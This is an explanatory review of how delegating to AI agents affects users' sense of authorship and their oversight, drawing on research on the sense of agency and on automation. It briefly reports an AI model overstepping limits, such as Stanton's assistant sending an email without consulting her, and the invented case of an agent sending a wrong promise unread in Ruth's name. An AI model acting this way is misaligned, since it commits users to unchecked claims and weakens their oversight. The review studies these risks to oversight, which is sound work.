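# How delegating to AI agents affects users' sense of authorship and their oversight

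## Software that acts in a person's name

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, accounts or files. Users delegate to an agent when they give it the authority to carry out a task on their behalf. Many agents work through the user's own accounts, so the emails they send, the code they change and the orders they charge to a credit card go out under the user's name. The user may have asked for exactly what the agent did or for something vaguer, and may not yet know that it has acted. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of causing an action and, through it, an event in the world. Their research gives some reason to expect that an agent's actions will feel different to users from actions they take themselves. Whether that difference makes people worse at supervising their agents is an open question.

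### An email its sender never read

Suppose Ruth, who organises training courses for a company, connects an agent to her work mailbox and tells it to handle scheduling emails. A colleague, Daniel, writes to ask whether the March course can move to the 14th. The agent reads the thread, finds the 14th free in Ruth's calendar and replies from her address, above her usual signature, that the 14th is fine and the trainer can make it. Ruth is in a meeting and never opens the reply. The reply is wrong about the trainer, who had told Ruth a week earlier, in a different thread, that the 14th was impossible.

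There are at least three ways to decide whose email it is. Felt authorship is how much a person experiences an action or piece of work as their own. Ruth did not choose the words or press send, and her mind was on the meeting, so she can hardly have experienced the reply as her own act when it went out. If she comes across it later, she may still feel that it is partly hers, since she set the agent to work and it did roughly what she wanted. Claimed authorship is whose work a person says it is when asked or when publishing it, and this can change within a day. Ruth may accept Daniel's thanks for the quick answer in the morning, then tell him in the afternoon, after the trainer has complained, that her assistant wrote it. Recorded authorship is whose action it is according to account names, signatures and logs. Here it is Ruth's, and Daniel cannot tell from the message that she neither wrote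 nor sent it.

| What happens | Felt authorship | Claimed authorship | Recorded authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth types the reply and sends it | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| The agent sends it unread; Ruth accepts Daniel's thanks | Weak or absent | Ruth | Ruth |
| The agent sends it unread; Ruth blames the agent for the wrong date | Weak or absent | The agent | Ruth |
| Ruth dictates the reply; the agent sends it from an address of its own | Mostly Ruth | Ruth | The agent |

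The entries for felt authorship are guesses wherever the agent is involved, and only experiments can settle them, but the people who build the system decide recorded authorship. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents in ChatGPT, will soon get their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one in on a scheduling thread. If Ruth's agent had replied from such an address, Daniel would have known he was dealing with an agent, though Ruth would have known no more about the trainer.

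Something close to the example has already happened. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of the AI governance organisation EqualAI, relays an account from the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant, a product called Instinct, sent an email on her behalf without consulting her first. Stanton described the email as innocuous. Other cases have ended worse, but this one shows that an assistant can send a message in a person's name without their knowledge and cause no visible harm.

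### Drafting and acting

People could send words they had not written long before agents existed, and an assistant that only drafts makes this easy. An agent differs from a drafting assistant in who takes the last step. The assistant's draft doesn't reach Daniel until Ruth presses send, and even if she sends it unread, the text is in front of her. An agent with permission to send can send the message itself, perhaps while she is asleep. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They write that handing over a whole task differs from taking advice because the system may also plan and carry out the actions. They add that most research on trust and reliance has looked at settings where the machine advises and the human decides. Findings from those settings may not apply to an agent that sends Ruth's email.

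The last step also matters because some actions are hard to undo. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, as Vogel observes, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. Ruth can correct a bad draft without consequence, but once Daniel has received the email and told twelve people to keep the 14th free, she can only apologise.

The same product may act on its own in one office and only draft in another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, users can require these agents to ask permission before sensitive steps such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. Some cases fall in between. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a software vendor's blog post, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. The tester contributed only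 his approval, and how much that counts as authorship or as checking depends on what he looked at before he gave it.

Wheeler and colleagues describe delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Ruth has given the agent the execution and, by telling it to keep threads moving without saying when to ask her, much of the leadership. She would probably say that she kept the final authority. Many people seem to want that arrangement. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, showing each of them nine scenarios from a pool of 45, one for each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health matters and professional tasks. Ruth's email belongs to both groups, since it is communication and also work. In their own words, respondents often favoured letting the AI do a large share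 of the task while a human stayed involved, kept watch or had the final say. Because they were reacting to written scenarios, their answers are evidence of what people want to keep but cannot show whether someone who keeps the final say goes on to use it.

Consumers can already use agents that send email and make purchases for them. Meta announced its personal agent, Muse, in a post dated 8 September (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse*). Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to Constantin (2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*), and can control the user's email and calendar on command, according to Albergotti (2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), but that figure does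 not show how many had connected a mailbox and let Muse send from it. OpenAI unveiled its Dots agents on 29 September. At launch they could connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). They can send email and make purchases through any accounts the user opens to them, though Keverenge reports that users still approve every purchase. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots are also on by default for organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so some employees may have an agent they did not seek out.

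### Checking and trusting

A user can approve an agent's work without checking it. Oversight is effective when checking finds and corrects the agent's errors, which takes more than feeling careful or looking busy. Wheeler and colleagues begin with an imagined user whose agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a recipe before she finishes her morning coffee. She approves all four with a tap. She has kept her authority over them, but whether she has overseen them depends on whether she would have noticed if the flight had been on the wrong day, which Wheeler and colleagues do not specify.

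Checking everything would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, so a user also has to judge what is worth checking. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task at hand. Ruth's agent may be close to perfect at finding free slots in a calendar and poor at remembering what a trainer said in another thread. If her trust were well calibrated, she would let it propose dates unsupervised but look at any message that made a promise for someone else. With too much trust she would miss the error about the 14th, and with too little she would reread a hundred correct replies. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues found that people who trusted the agent more also wanted to automate more. This result concerns how much people trusted the agent, and to learn whether their trust was calibrated, a researcher would have to compare it with how often a real agent got the task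 right.

### Two opposite mistakes

Users can misjudge their authorship in two ways. One is to disown what the agent did for them. Ruth does this if she tells the trainer that "the AI did that", even though she connected the agent to her mailbox, gave it the instruction and left it free to send. If she thinks the reply had nothing to do with her, she has little reason to ring the trainer, put things right with Daniel or change the agent's settings.

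The opposite mistake is for users to treat words as their own when they neither chose nor checked them. Suppose Daniel stops Ruth in the corridor and asks whether the trainer is definitely free. Ruth glances at the thread, sees that claim in an email sent in her name, and tells him yes. In one respect this is worse than disowning the email, because Ruth has now vouched for something no person has checked, and Daniel is likely to stop asking.

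Users who say "that wasn't me" are sometimes right, however. If Stanton had never given Instinct permission to send messages, she was right to say that it had acted without her. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it, and concedes that society has yet to settle what authorisation means when software acts. Until it does, in some cases nobody will be able to say with confidence whether a user is dodging responsibility or giving an accurate report. Ruth's case is easier than most real ones because the example specifies what she told the agent to do.

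The marketing encourages over-claiming. Reynar quotes OpenAI's description of a dot as "an extension of you", and a user who took the phrase literally would treat whatever the dot wrote as their own considered words. A slogan is poor evidence of how people feel about their agents, but this one suggests that it may be hard to correct one of the two mistakes without encouraging the other. Firmly reminding Ruth that she answers for everything her agent sends might stop her from disowning the email, but it might also make her readier to vouch for messages she has never read.

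### From authorship to oversight

These ideas suggest that delegation changes people's sense of authorship, and that this change then weakens their checking, makes them less willing to take responsibility and leaves their trust less well calibrated. This may be true, but each step needs its own evidence. To show that delegation changes authorship, researchers have to compare people who carry out an action with people who delegate it, and measure what both groups feel and claim. Even a large difference would not show that authorship affects how many errors people catch. To test that, researchers have to vary how far people feel that the work is theirs while holding constant what they can see of it, how much time they have and how often the agent goes wrong, and then count the errors they catch. Responsibility and trust also need separate measures. For example, Ruth could spot the wrong date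 and blame the agent for it, or accept the blame for a mistake she had no chance of spotting.

Ruth did not feel that the reply was hers, and she did not catch the mistake in it, but the first may not have caused the second. She never opened the message, and no sense of authorship, however strong, would have let her find an error in something she had not read. Delegation removed both her view of the work and her sense of having done it, so the two losses would occur together even if neither affected the other. The influence might also run the other way, since someone who checks an agent's draft line by line and rewrites half of it may come to feel like its author as a result. Or a high opinion of the agent might lead a user both to stop reading its emails and to stop thinking of them as their own.

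It is not even clear whether a weaker sense of authorship makes people check work less carefully or more carefully. A law firm partner who signs a junior colleague's letter has little sense of having written it, and may read it very carefully for that reason. Most people, however, have missed typing errors in pages they wrote themselves. If some distance from a text makes its faults easier to see, then losing the feeling of authorship could improve checking, at least among users who look at the agent's work at all.

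Many design decisions depend on whether a weaker sense of authorship causes weaker oversight or only accompanies it. If it is a cause, an interface that makes Ruth feel more involved should also lead her to catch more wrong dates. If it isn't, the same interface would make her feel more like the author of her emails without making them more accurate, and she would benefit more from one that showed her the message about the trainer before it was sent.

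## How people come to feel that they did something

When Ruth types a reply to Daniel and presses send, she knows without working it out that she sent it. Psychologists disagree about where this certainty comes from. If an AI agent sends the reply instead, then on some accounts Ruth should hardly feel that it is her doing, while on others she may feel this quite strongly, as long as the email does what she wanted.

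### Feeling and judgement

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) divides the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency is an automatic sense that one did or didn't cause a movement or event. The judgement of agency is a belief about who caused it, which usually builds on the feeling but also draws on background knowledge, such as knowing that nobody else was in the room.

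Ruth feels that she is writing an email as she types and watches the letters appear. If Daniel asks her a month later whether she wrote it, she can only judge, perhaps from the signature, the time on the message or how much it sounds like her. Her judgement can also differ from the authorship she claims. Synofzik and colleagues think that the two best-known theories of agency each deal with either the feeling or the judgement and neglect the other.

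### Predicting what a movement will do

The first of these theories, the comparator model, grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a light switch. When a person wants the light on, the brain sends the muscles a command to reach out and press the switch. A copy of the command (the "efference copy") goes to an internal model that predicts what the person will see and feel. The brain then compares this prediction with what the person actually sees and feels. If the light comes on as predicted, the person feels that they turned it on. If it stays off or comes on in the wrong colour, the sense of agency drops.

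The brain predicts the sensory results of movements partly to control those movements. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a motor system that had to wait for feedback would be slow to correct its errors. According to the comparator model, people also rely on the same mechanism to recognize which events they caused.

A good deal of evidence fits this. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews experiments in which people moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. When the virtual hand moved at an angle to their own, they more readily attributed its movement to someone else, and delays had similar effects. In *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues, 2017), 23 students played a game in which they moved a cursor to catch falling letters. In rounds where the researchers made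 the cursor stray from the mouse's movements, the students' ratings of their control fell by about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

But a straying cursor is both unwanted and unpredicted, so results like this can't show which of the two lowers the sense of agency. Schreiner and colleagues separated them in two experiments with 16 participants each. People flicked a pen towards a target on a screen, with their arm under a cloak and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. Participants felt more responsible for the colour when it was green, and the accuracy of their movement made little difference. According to the comparator model, people who missed should have expected red and felt little agency over a false green. Schreiner and colleagues conclude instead that people compare the result with their goal and need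 no prediction from the movement. They call this the ideomotor model.

They also cite an earlier finding that people accept responsibility for typing errors that someone else inserted without their knowledge. This is closer to Ruth's situation than a pen and a target, because these people looked at a text, thought it was their own and took responsibility for its mistakes.

The results of the pen experiments have two other possible explanations. Green meant success, and people may simply like to take credit for successes. Schreiner and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out. The brain's predictions may also be too coarse to register a near miss, in which case the results would not count against the comparator model. This second explanation seems less likely, because the ratings still followed the colour much more than the movement when the pen had landed 80 to 120 pixels outside the target.

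### Inferring authorship from a thought

The psychologist Daniel Wegner gave movement a much smaller role. In his account, people infer that they caused an event in roughly the way they infer the cause of anything else. They feel like its author when they thought about it beforehand (priority), the thought fits what happened (consistency), and they see no other likely cause (exclusivity). If Ruth is thinking that a door should be shut and it swings shut, she may briefly feel that she did it, until she sees someone else's hand on the handle.

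Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman tested this in *Vicarious Agency* with an experiment called "helping hands". Participants watched themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward and made a series of hand movements, so that this person's hands appeared where the participants' own would normally be. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement reported a stronger feeling of controlling the hands, and their skin also responded more when someone snapped a rubber band on the other person's wrist. Instructions that came after the movement had no such effect. According to *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action*, many later studies have found the same effect in other settings, including with moving squares on a screen and other people's eye movements.

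The comparator model does not easily explain this result. As Synofzik and colleagues point out, the participants kept their arms still, so there was presumably no efference copy and no detailed prediction for the brain to compare. Hearing an instruction in advance seems to have partly taken the place of a motor command.

Synofzik and colleagues also object to Wegner's account. The nervous system must constantly separate the effects of its own movements from everything else, and an inference made after the event would arrive too late for that. Such an inference also seems to require concepts, yet crickets, which probably have none, can tell their own sounds from those made by others. Synofzik and colleagues conclude that Wegner's account is mainly about judgements.

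### Combining the signals

If people can feel agency because of a motor signal in one case and an overheard instruction in another, perhaps they use whatever evidence they have. This is the idea behind cue integration, which Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow from research on perception. People who judge the size of an object by sight and touch combine the two, and they rely more on touch when an experimenter blurs what they can see. In the simplest version, the combined estimate Ŝ is a weighted sum of the estimates Sᵢ from the separate cues:

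Ŝ = Σᵢ wᵢSᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of cue i, meaning how much it fluctuates, so a steadier cue gets a larger weight. As an invented example, suppose Ruth is typing her own reply, on a scale where 0 stands for "certainly not me" and 100 for "certainly me". Her motor signals indicate 95, with a standard deviation of 5. The situation, including what is on the screen and who else could have put it there, indicates 70, with a standard deviation of 15. The inverse variances are 1/25 = 0.04 and 1/225 ≈ 0.0044, which give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined estimate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5. If her motor signals were as noisy as the situational cue, each would have a weight of 0.5 and the estimate would fall to 82.5. The same situation can therefore have a small or large effect on the estimate, depending on how reliable the brain's other cues are.

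Moore and Fletcher prefer a Bayesian version, which adds what a person believed beforehand. The probability that "I did it", given the motor signals and the other cues, is then proportional to p(motor signals | I did it) × p(other cues | I did it) × p(I did it). The last term is the prior belief, and a strong one can dominate the result. (Multiplying the first two terms assumes that the cues are independent of each other, which won't always be true.)

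This approach can account for some strange cases. Moore and Fletcher describe a study in which surgeons stimulated the surface of seven patients' brains. Strong stimulation of a region in the parietal cortex made patients report that they had moved when they hadn't, while stimulation of a region in the premotor cortex made them move without knowing it. The patients could not see their bodies, so whether they felt they had moved seems to have depended on the presence or absence of an internal signal of intention. Moore and Fletcher argue that neither of the older theories can explain this.

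They concede, though, that the evidence for cue integration is indirect. A direct test would vary the reliability of two agency cues separately and check whether their weights change as the formula requires. Schreiner and colleagues add that if an experiment finds no influence of motor prediction, a supporter of cue integration can always reply that that cue's weight had dropped to zero. The theory will fit almost any result unless someone specifies the weights in advance.

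### Easy choices

In all of these accounts, what happens during or after an action is important. Chambon and colleagues review evidence that part of the sense of agency arises earlier, while a person is choosing what to do.

In an experiment by Wenke and colleagues, participants pressed a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. Just before the arrow appeared, the researchers flashed another one too briefly for participants to see consciously. Each key press made a coloured patch appear, and participants later rated how much control they had felt over each colour. They felt more control over colours that followed a press in the same direction as the hidden arrow, although their actual influence was no greater. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to fluency, meaning that a matching hidden arrow made the correct key easier to select. In a later experiment, Chambon and Haggard changed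 the timing so that matching arrows slowed people down. Participants still felt more control, so faster responses do not explain the effect.

The effect seems to be small. Sidarus and colleagues made it harder for students to choose where to move by covering the falling letters with visual noise. Ratings of control fell by about 6 points, compared with about 50 for a straying cursor. The hidden-arrow result is also not completely reliable, since *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming*, a study of functional movement disorders, found no significant effect on agency ratings.

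People may treat ease as a sign of control because, in daily life, a choice often feels easy when they know what they are doing and will get the result they want. But ease is a poor sign of control when someone else has made the choice easy.

### Measuring agency by timing

Most of the results so far come from asking people how much control they felt. These answers are closer to judgements than to feelings, and people may shape them to suit the experimenter or themselves. Many researchers have therefore used an indirect measure, intentional binding, which is the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) first reported this tendency.

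*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a way to measure binding with a clock. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. In one block of trials, they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed. In another, they hear a tone and report where the hand was when it sounded. These two blocks provide baselines, because people misjudge the timing of single events too. In the remaining blocks, the key press causes the tone, and participants report the time of one or the other. Researchers then calculate how far each report has moved from its baseline. Suppose a participant reports a lone key press 50 milliseconds too early, but only 30 milliseconds too early when a tone follows. The reported time of the press has moved 20 milliseconds towards the tone. If the reported time of the tone has moved 45 milliseconds towards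 the press, total binding is 65 milliseconds.

The other method is to ask for the length of the interval directly:

error = estimated interval − actual interval

If a participant presses a key, hears a tone 250 milliseconds later and estimates the gap at 180 milliseconds, the error is −70 milliseconds. One such trial proves little, since people misjudge short intervals anyway. If a machine then pushes the participant's finger down onto the key and the estimate is 230 milliseconds, the error is only −20 milliseconds. The 50-millisecond difference between the two errors would be attributed to the participant having acted voluntarily in the first case.

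Researchers have disagreed for years about whether voluntary action explains binding. Haggard and colleagues found that when magnetic stimulation of the brain caused the movement, people perceived it and the tone as further apart in time, which suggested that binding depends on intention. However, later researchers found binding between events that no participant had caused, and between other people's actions and their outcomes. The 2022 review *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* finds comparable binding with and without intended actions. Where intention made a difference, the effect was rather small.

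Many critics think that binding reflects a belief about causes. In *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, Legaspi and Toyoizumi compare binding to ventriloquism, in which the voice seems to come from the dummy because the brain assumes that the sound and the moving mouth have one source. In their model, when the brain infers that a key press caused a tone, it adjusts the perceived times of both towards the interval it expects between a cause and its effect. The two events seem closer together if that interval is shorter than the real one, and further apart if it is longer. The second case allows the model to account for the result with magnetic stimulation as well.

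In *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, Tanaka (2024) tested this idea on 76 people. Their key presses caused a tone immediately, after 250 milliseconds or after 500 milliseconds. Tanaka fitted twelve models to their answers, and the models with causal inference generally did better than the others. Participants appeared to expect a key press to have an almost immediate effect, and compression was greatest at the longest delay.

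If binding measures perceived causation, people may show less of it when a machine is involved only because they are less sure what caused what or expect a slower response. Results showing reduced binding therefore need support from other measures, but different measures often give conflicting results. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) cites several studies in which binding and people's own ratings were uncorrelated. The experiments also cover only fractions of a second, so they provide no direct evidence about an email that goes out two hours after anyone thought of it.

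### Whose choice was it?

Binding is also limited as a way to study delegation because it concerns the link between an action and its outcome, and people can perform an action themselves when the choice behind it came from elsewhere. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) develops this point from "forcing" in stage magic, in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator believes the choice was free. The spectator does take the card, and may show normal binding between taking it and what follows, but is mistaken about where the choice came from. Toida calls the link between a choice and its felt author "authorship binding", and notes that this is a theoretical relation and not a new measure.

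Kong proposes three levels of the sense of agency. Decision-level agency is the experience of making a decision and committing to it, action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling a movement, and outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an effect in the world. Kong thinks researchers have studied outcome-level agency a great deal, action-level agency somewhat less, and decision-level agency hardly at all. People can have decision-level agency without moving, for example when they decide not to answer a message. Kong also cites a study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues in which participants reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had.

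These levels help describe what Ruth gives up in different arrangements with her agent. The entries below follow from the definitions and Kong's predictions, and nobody has yet confirmed them by experiment.

| How Daniel gets his answer | Decision | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth settles on the 14th and types the reply | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| The agent recommends the 14th; Ruth agrees and types the reply | Weaker | Strong | Strong |
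| Ruth settles on the 14th; the agent writes and sends the reply | Strong | Absent | Uncertain |
| The agent picks the 14th and replies under a general instruction | Strong for the instruction, absent for the date | Absent | Uncertain |

The second row is Kong's prediction that suggestions from an AI will lower people's ratings of agency over their decisions but leave outcome measures unchanged. Toida's magicians give a reason to doubt that this will always hold. A spectator who doesn't see that someone else has steered their choice may feel no loss of agency. Ruth might read "I suggest the 14th" and feel that the date was the agent's idea. If the agent merely listed the 14th first among five free dates, she might pick it and feel that she had decided entirely for herself.

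### What the accounts predict for Ruth's email

Ruth cannot have any feeling about the agent's reply while she is in her meeting and hasn't seen it. Chambon and colleagues observe that nobody can feel agency over an event before registering it. Suppose she opens her sent mail at four o'clock and finds the reply, but does not notice at first that it is wrong about the trainer.

The comparator model predicts that Ruth would feel little or no agency over the reply. She made no movement that led directly to it, so her brain had no prediction to compare it with. Her last relevant movement was typing the instruction to the agent, perhaps days before, and her motor system could have predicted only that letters would appear in a box. The delay would further weaken the link between her typing and the reply. The model's prediction would be the same even if every word of the email were right.

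Wegner's three conditions also point to a weak sense of agency, though less firmly. Ruth had thought about keeping her scheduling moving but not about the 14th, so priority and consistency hold only in part. Exclusivity fails as soon as she remembers the agent. But suppose she had left the meeting intending to tell Daniel that the 14th was fine, and found those words already above her signature, with no sign that an agent had written them. All three conditions would nearly hold, much as they did for people who heard what the hands in the mirror were about to do. On Wegner's account, Ruth's sense of authorship therefore depends partly on how visible the software makes the agent.

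The ideomotor model makes the opposite prediction from the comparator model. Ruth wanted Daniel to have a date, and he has one. Because the result matches her goal, she should feel that it is her doing, at least until she remembers what the trainer told her. An error she has not noticed would not weaken that feeling, because she still believes she got what she wanted.

This derivation has a serious gap because participants in the pen experiments always moved, even when they missed, whereas Ruth did nothing. Sidarus and colleagues describe an earlier version of the letter-catching game that comes closer to her case. In some rounds, target letters sometimes vanished by themselves, which was what the players were trying to achieve. The players knew their results had improved, but they reported less agency than in rounds where letters vanished only when caught. Getting the result they want may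 not be enough to make people feel they did something when it plainly happens without them.

Cue integration could support either prediction, depending on how the brain treats the missing motor signal. If the brain treats it as no information, all the weight goes to the situation, and Ruth's estimate is 70 with the invented figures used earlier. But her brain may treat sitting in a meeting with her hands on the table as a reliable sign that she didn't send anything. If the motor cue then has a value of 0 with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 70 = 7. Moore and Fletcher's formula does not settle which prediction is right. Her prior belief matters too, and a user who thinks of an agent as an extension of herself will start from a higher figure than one who thinks of it as an assistant.

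Fluency has no bearing on a reply that Ruth did not choose, but it would matter if the agent had shown her a single draft and a button to approve it. Pressing the button is an easy choice, so the experiments suggest that she would feel slightly more in control than if she had to pick among three plausible drafts, even though picking among three would give her more say.

Delegating a task does not necessarily weaken a person's sense of agency. People tend to feel less agency when they make no movement, when the result comes after a long delay, or when something else could visibly have caused it, and more when the result matches what they intended. The effect of delegating to another person is not obvious either, but *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes one experiment in which commanders felt less agency when they ordered someone else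 to act than when they acted themselves. The paper also reports that automation lowered people's sense of agency in some experiments and raised it in others.

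## What happens to that feeling when a machine carries out the action

When a machine takes over part of a task, people usually report less control over the result. In some experiments they report more control, and in others they report less even as intentional binding gets stronger. Most of this research involves steering something or pressing keys, and only a few studies resemble Ruth giving an agent an instruction and leaving it to act.

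### Four levels of autopilot

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) put 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, in a flight simulator. Their aircraft followed a planned route until another one appeared in its way. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

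The researchers varied how many of these steps the computer took. At the lowest level of automation, participants did all three themselves. At the second, the computer chose the heading, and participants set and engaged it. At the third, the computer also set the heading, and participants only pressed the button to engage it. Under full automation, they just watched. After each trial, they estimated the time between the button press (or, under full automation, a light that marked the engagement) and the message. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step the computer took over, the interval seemed longer, which indicates weaker binding, and the ratings fell.

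Participants pressed the same button at every level except full automation, and the same kind of message followed. The interval still seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer again when the computer had also set it. This is hard to explain by the brain comparing what it expects from a button press with what then happens, because the press never changed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action also contribute to the sense of agency. If they are right, Ruth would feel less agency over a finished draft she merely approved than over a reply she wrote, even though she pressed send both times.

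At the shortest delay, however, automation did not significantly change the interval estimates. Within each person, binding and ratings were closely correlated (average r between interval estimates and ratings = −0.84), and Berberian and colleagues take this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, one per level of automation, and two measures that both respond to automation will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether people who felt less agency did the job worse, and left that question to later research.

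### Small and large amounts of help

The sense of agency does not always fall steadily as help increases. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues asked 24 people to move a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to whichever of two targets they liked. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with mild, medium or high force, or not at all. At the high setting, the pointer went to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each hit, and participants estimated the delay.

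Without help from the software, participants in Coyle and colleagues' study underestimated the delay between their action and its result by 16.8 milliseconds on average, and with mild help by 16.3. They overestimated it by 9.9 milliseconds with medium help and by 4.5 with high help. Only the change from mild to medium help was statistically significant. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed the mild help, but this did not seem to weaken binding, the tendency to underestimate the delay. Coyle and colleagues had expected binding to decline gradually as help increased, and suggest that there may be a tipping point instead. The evidence for one is only suggestive, because the change of 26 milliseconds is small compared with the variation between people (standard deviations of 70 to 86 milliseconds). They also designed the task so that the software would almost never mistake which target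 a person wanted, whereas an agent that answers email often has to guess what its user wants.

Robot arms show a similar loss on a larger scale. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer one towards objects with a joystick. Software blended their commands with its own:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

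At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the software chooses the direction. Suppose the user pushes the joystick straight ahead while the software aims 60 degrees to the left. At α = 0.5 the arm moves 30 degrees to the left, and at α = 0.75 about 46 degrees. The user still sets the speed, and the arm moves only when the joystick does.

Higher values of α improved performance but lowered participants' reported sense of agency. Collier and colleagues propose the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement as a running indicator of this loss. If the user is already pushing towards the goal, the angle is zero, so the indicator shows no loss however large α is. They also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries tried manual control and full autonomy over three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but manual control had the higher average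 satisfaction score.

Drivers, too, can feel less agency when a machine helps only a little. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a simulator study in which the car corrected the steering only when it was leaving the road, and drivers reported less agency than when they drove unaided. In another study, drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency, especially if they were older. This delay is weak support for the review's view that losing a sense of agency is one reason drivers stop paying attention. Drivers who have not had to use the pedals are less ready to brake, whatever they feel about the car, and the review attributes the delay to a lack of motor preparation and the demands of switching tasks.

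### Help that raises agency

In a game described in the same review, players moved a dot towards a goal while the computer silently ignored any command that would have moved it the wrong way. When a delay in the controls made the game very difficult, players reported more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command, even though the help gave them less influence over the dot. Another research group later found the same effect in players who knew about the help.

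The review's explanation is that reaching the goal has the most influence on people's sense of agency when a task is hard to control. But automation seems to raise the sense of agency only up to a point. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) summarises work by Ueda and colleagues in which more automation improved performance and, at low and medium levels, also raised the sense of agency. Beyond about 90 per cent automation, performance kept improving but agency fell. Ueda and colleagues suggest that at this point people could no longer credit the good performance to themselves.

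The kind of help may matter as much as the amount. In a study of a remotely operated construction machine, reported in the driving review, software that blended the operator's path with an ideal path improved performance and left the sense of agency about as high as under manual control. Software that steered towards the goal greatly weakened the sense of agency. The review's explanation is that operators need to see the machine respond to them from moment to moment as well as get the right result. Collier's robot arm fits this pattern, since its software also steered straight for a goal. An agent that writes a whole reply while Ruth is in a meeting gives her no moment-to-moment response.

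A user's sense of agency can therefore rise while their actual control falls. That may be pleasant in a game, but it is a poor basis for supervision. If the machine silently discards a player's wrong commands, the player can't tell from the dot's movements how often they were wrong.

### Giving an order

Someone who delegates gives an instruction and then takes no part in carrying it out, unlike someone steering a robot arm or a car, who controls it throughout. *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) studied a very simple form of delegation between two people. A leader pressed a key whenever they liked, which caused a tone that signalled a follower to press a key as well.

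In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders judged the time between their own key press and the tone to be shorter than followers did. They also gave shorter estimates of the time between the tone and the follower's key press, as though the follower's action were partly an effect of their own. In a second experiment, with 24 people, the follower's key press caused another tone. Neither leaders nor followers showed any sign of binding between that key press and the second tone. Pfister and colleagues suggest that leaders may have shown none because they knew someone else had caused the tone, because it came too long after their own action, or because too much had happened in between.

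In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the follower with a computer. They ran their first experiment online and analysed data from 35 people. Participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. The gaps between these events varied from 200 to 700 milliseconds. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

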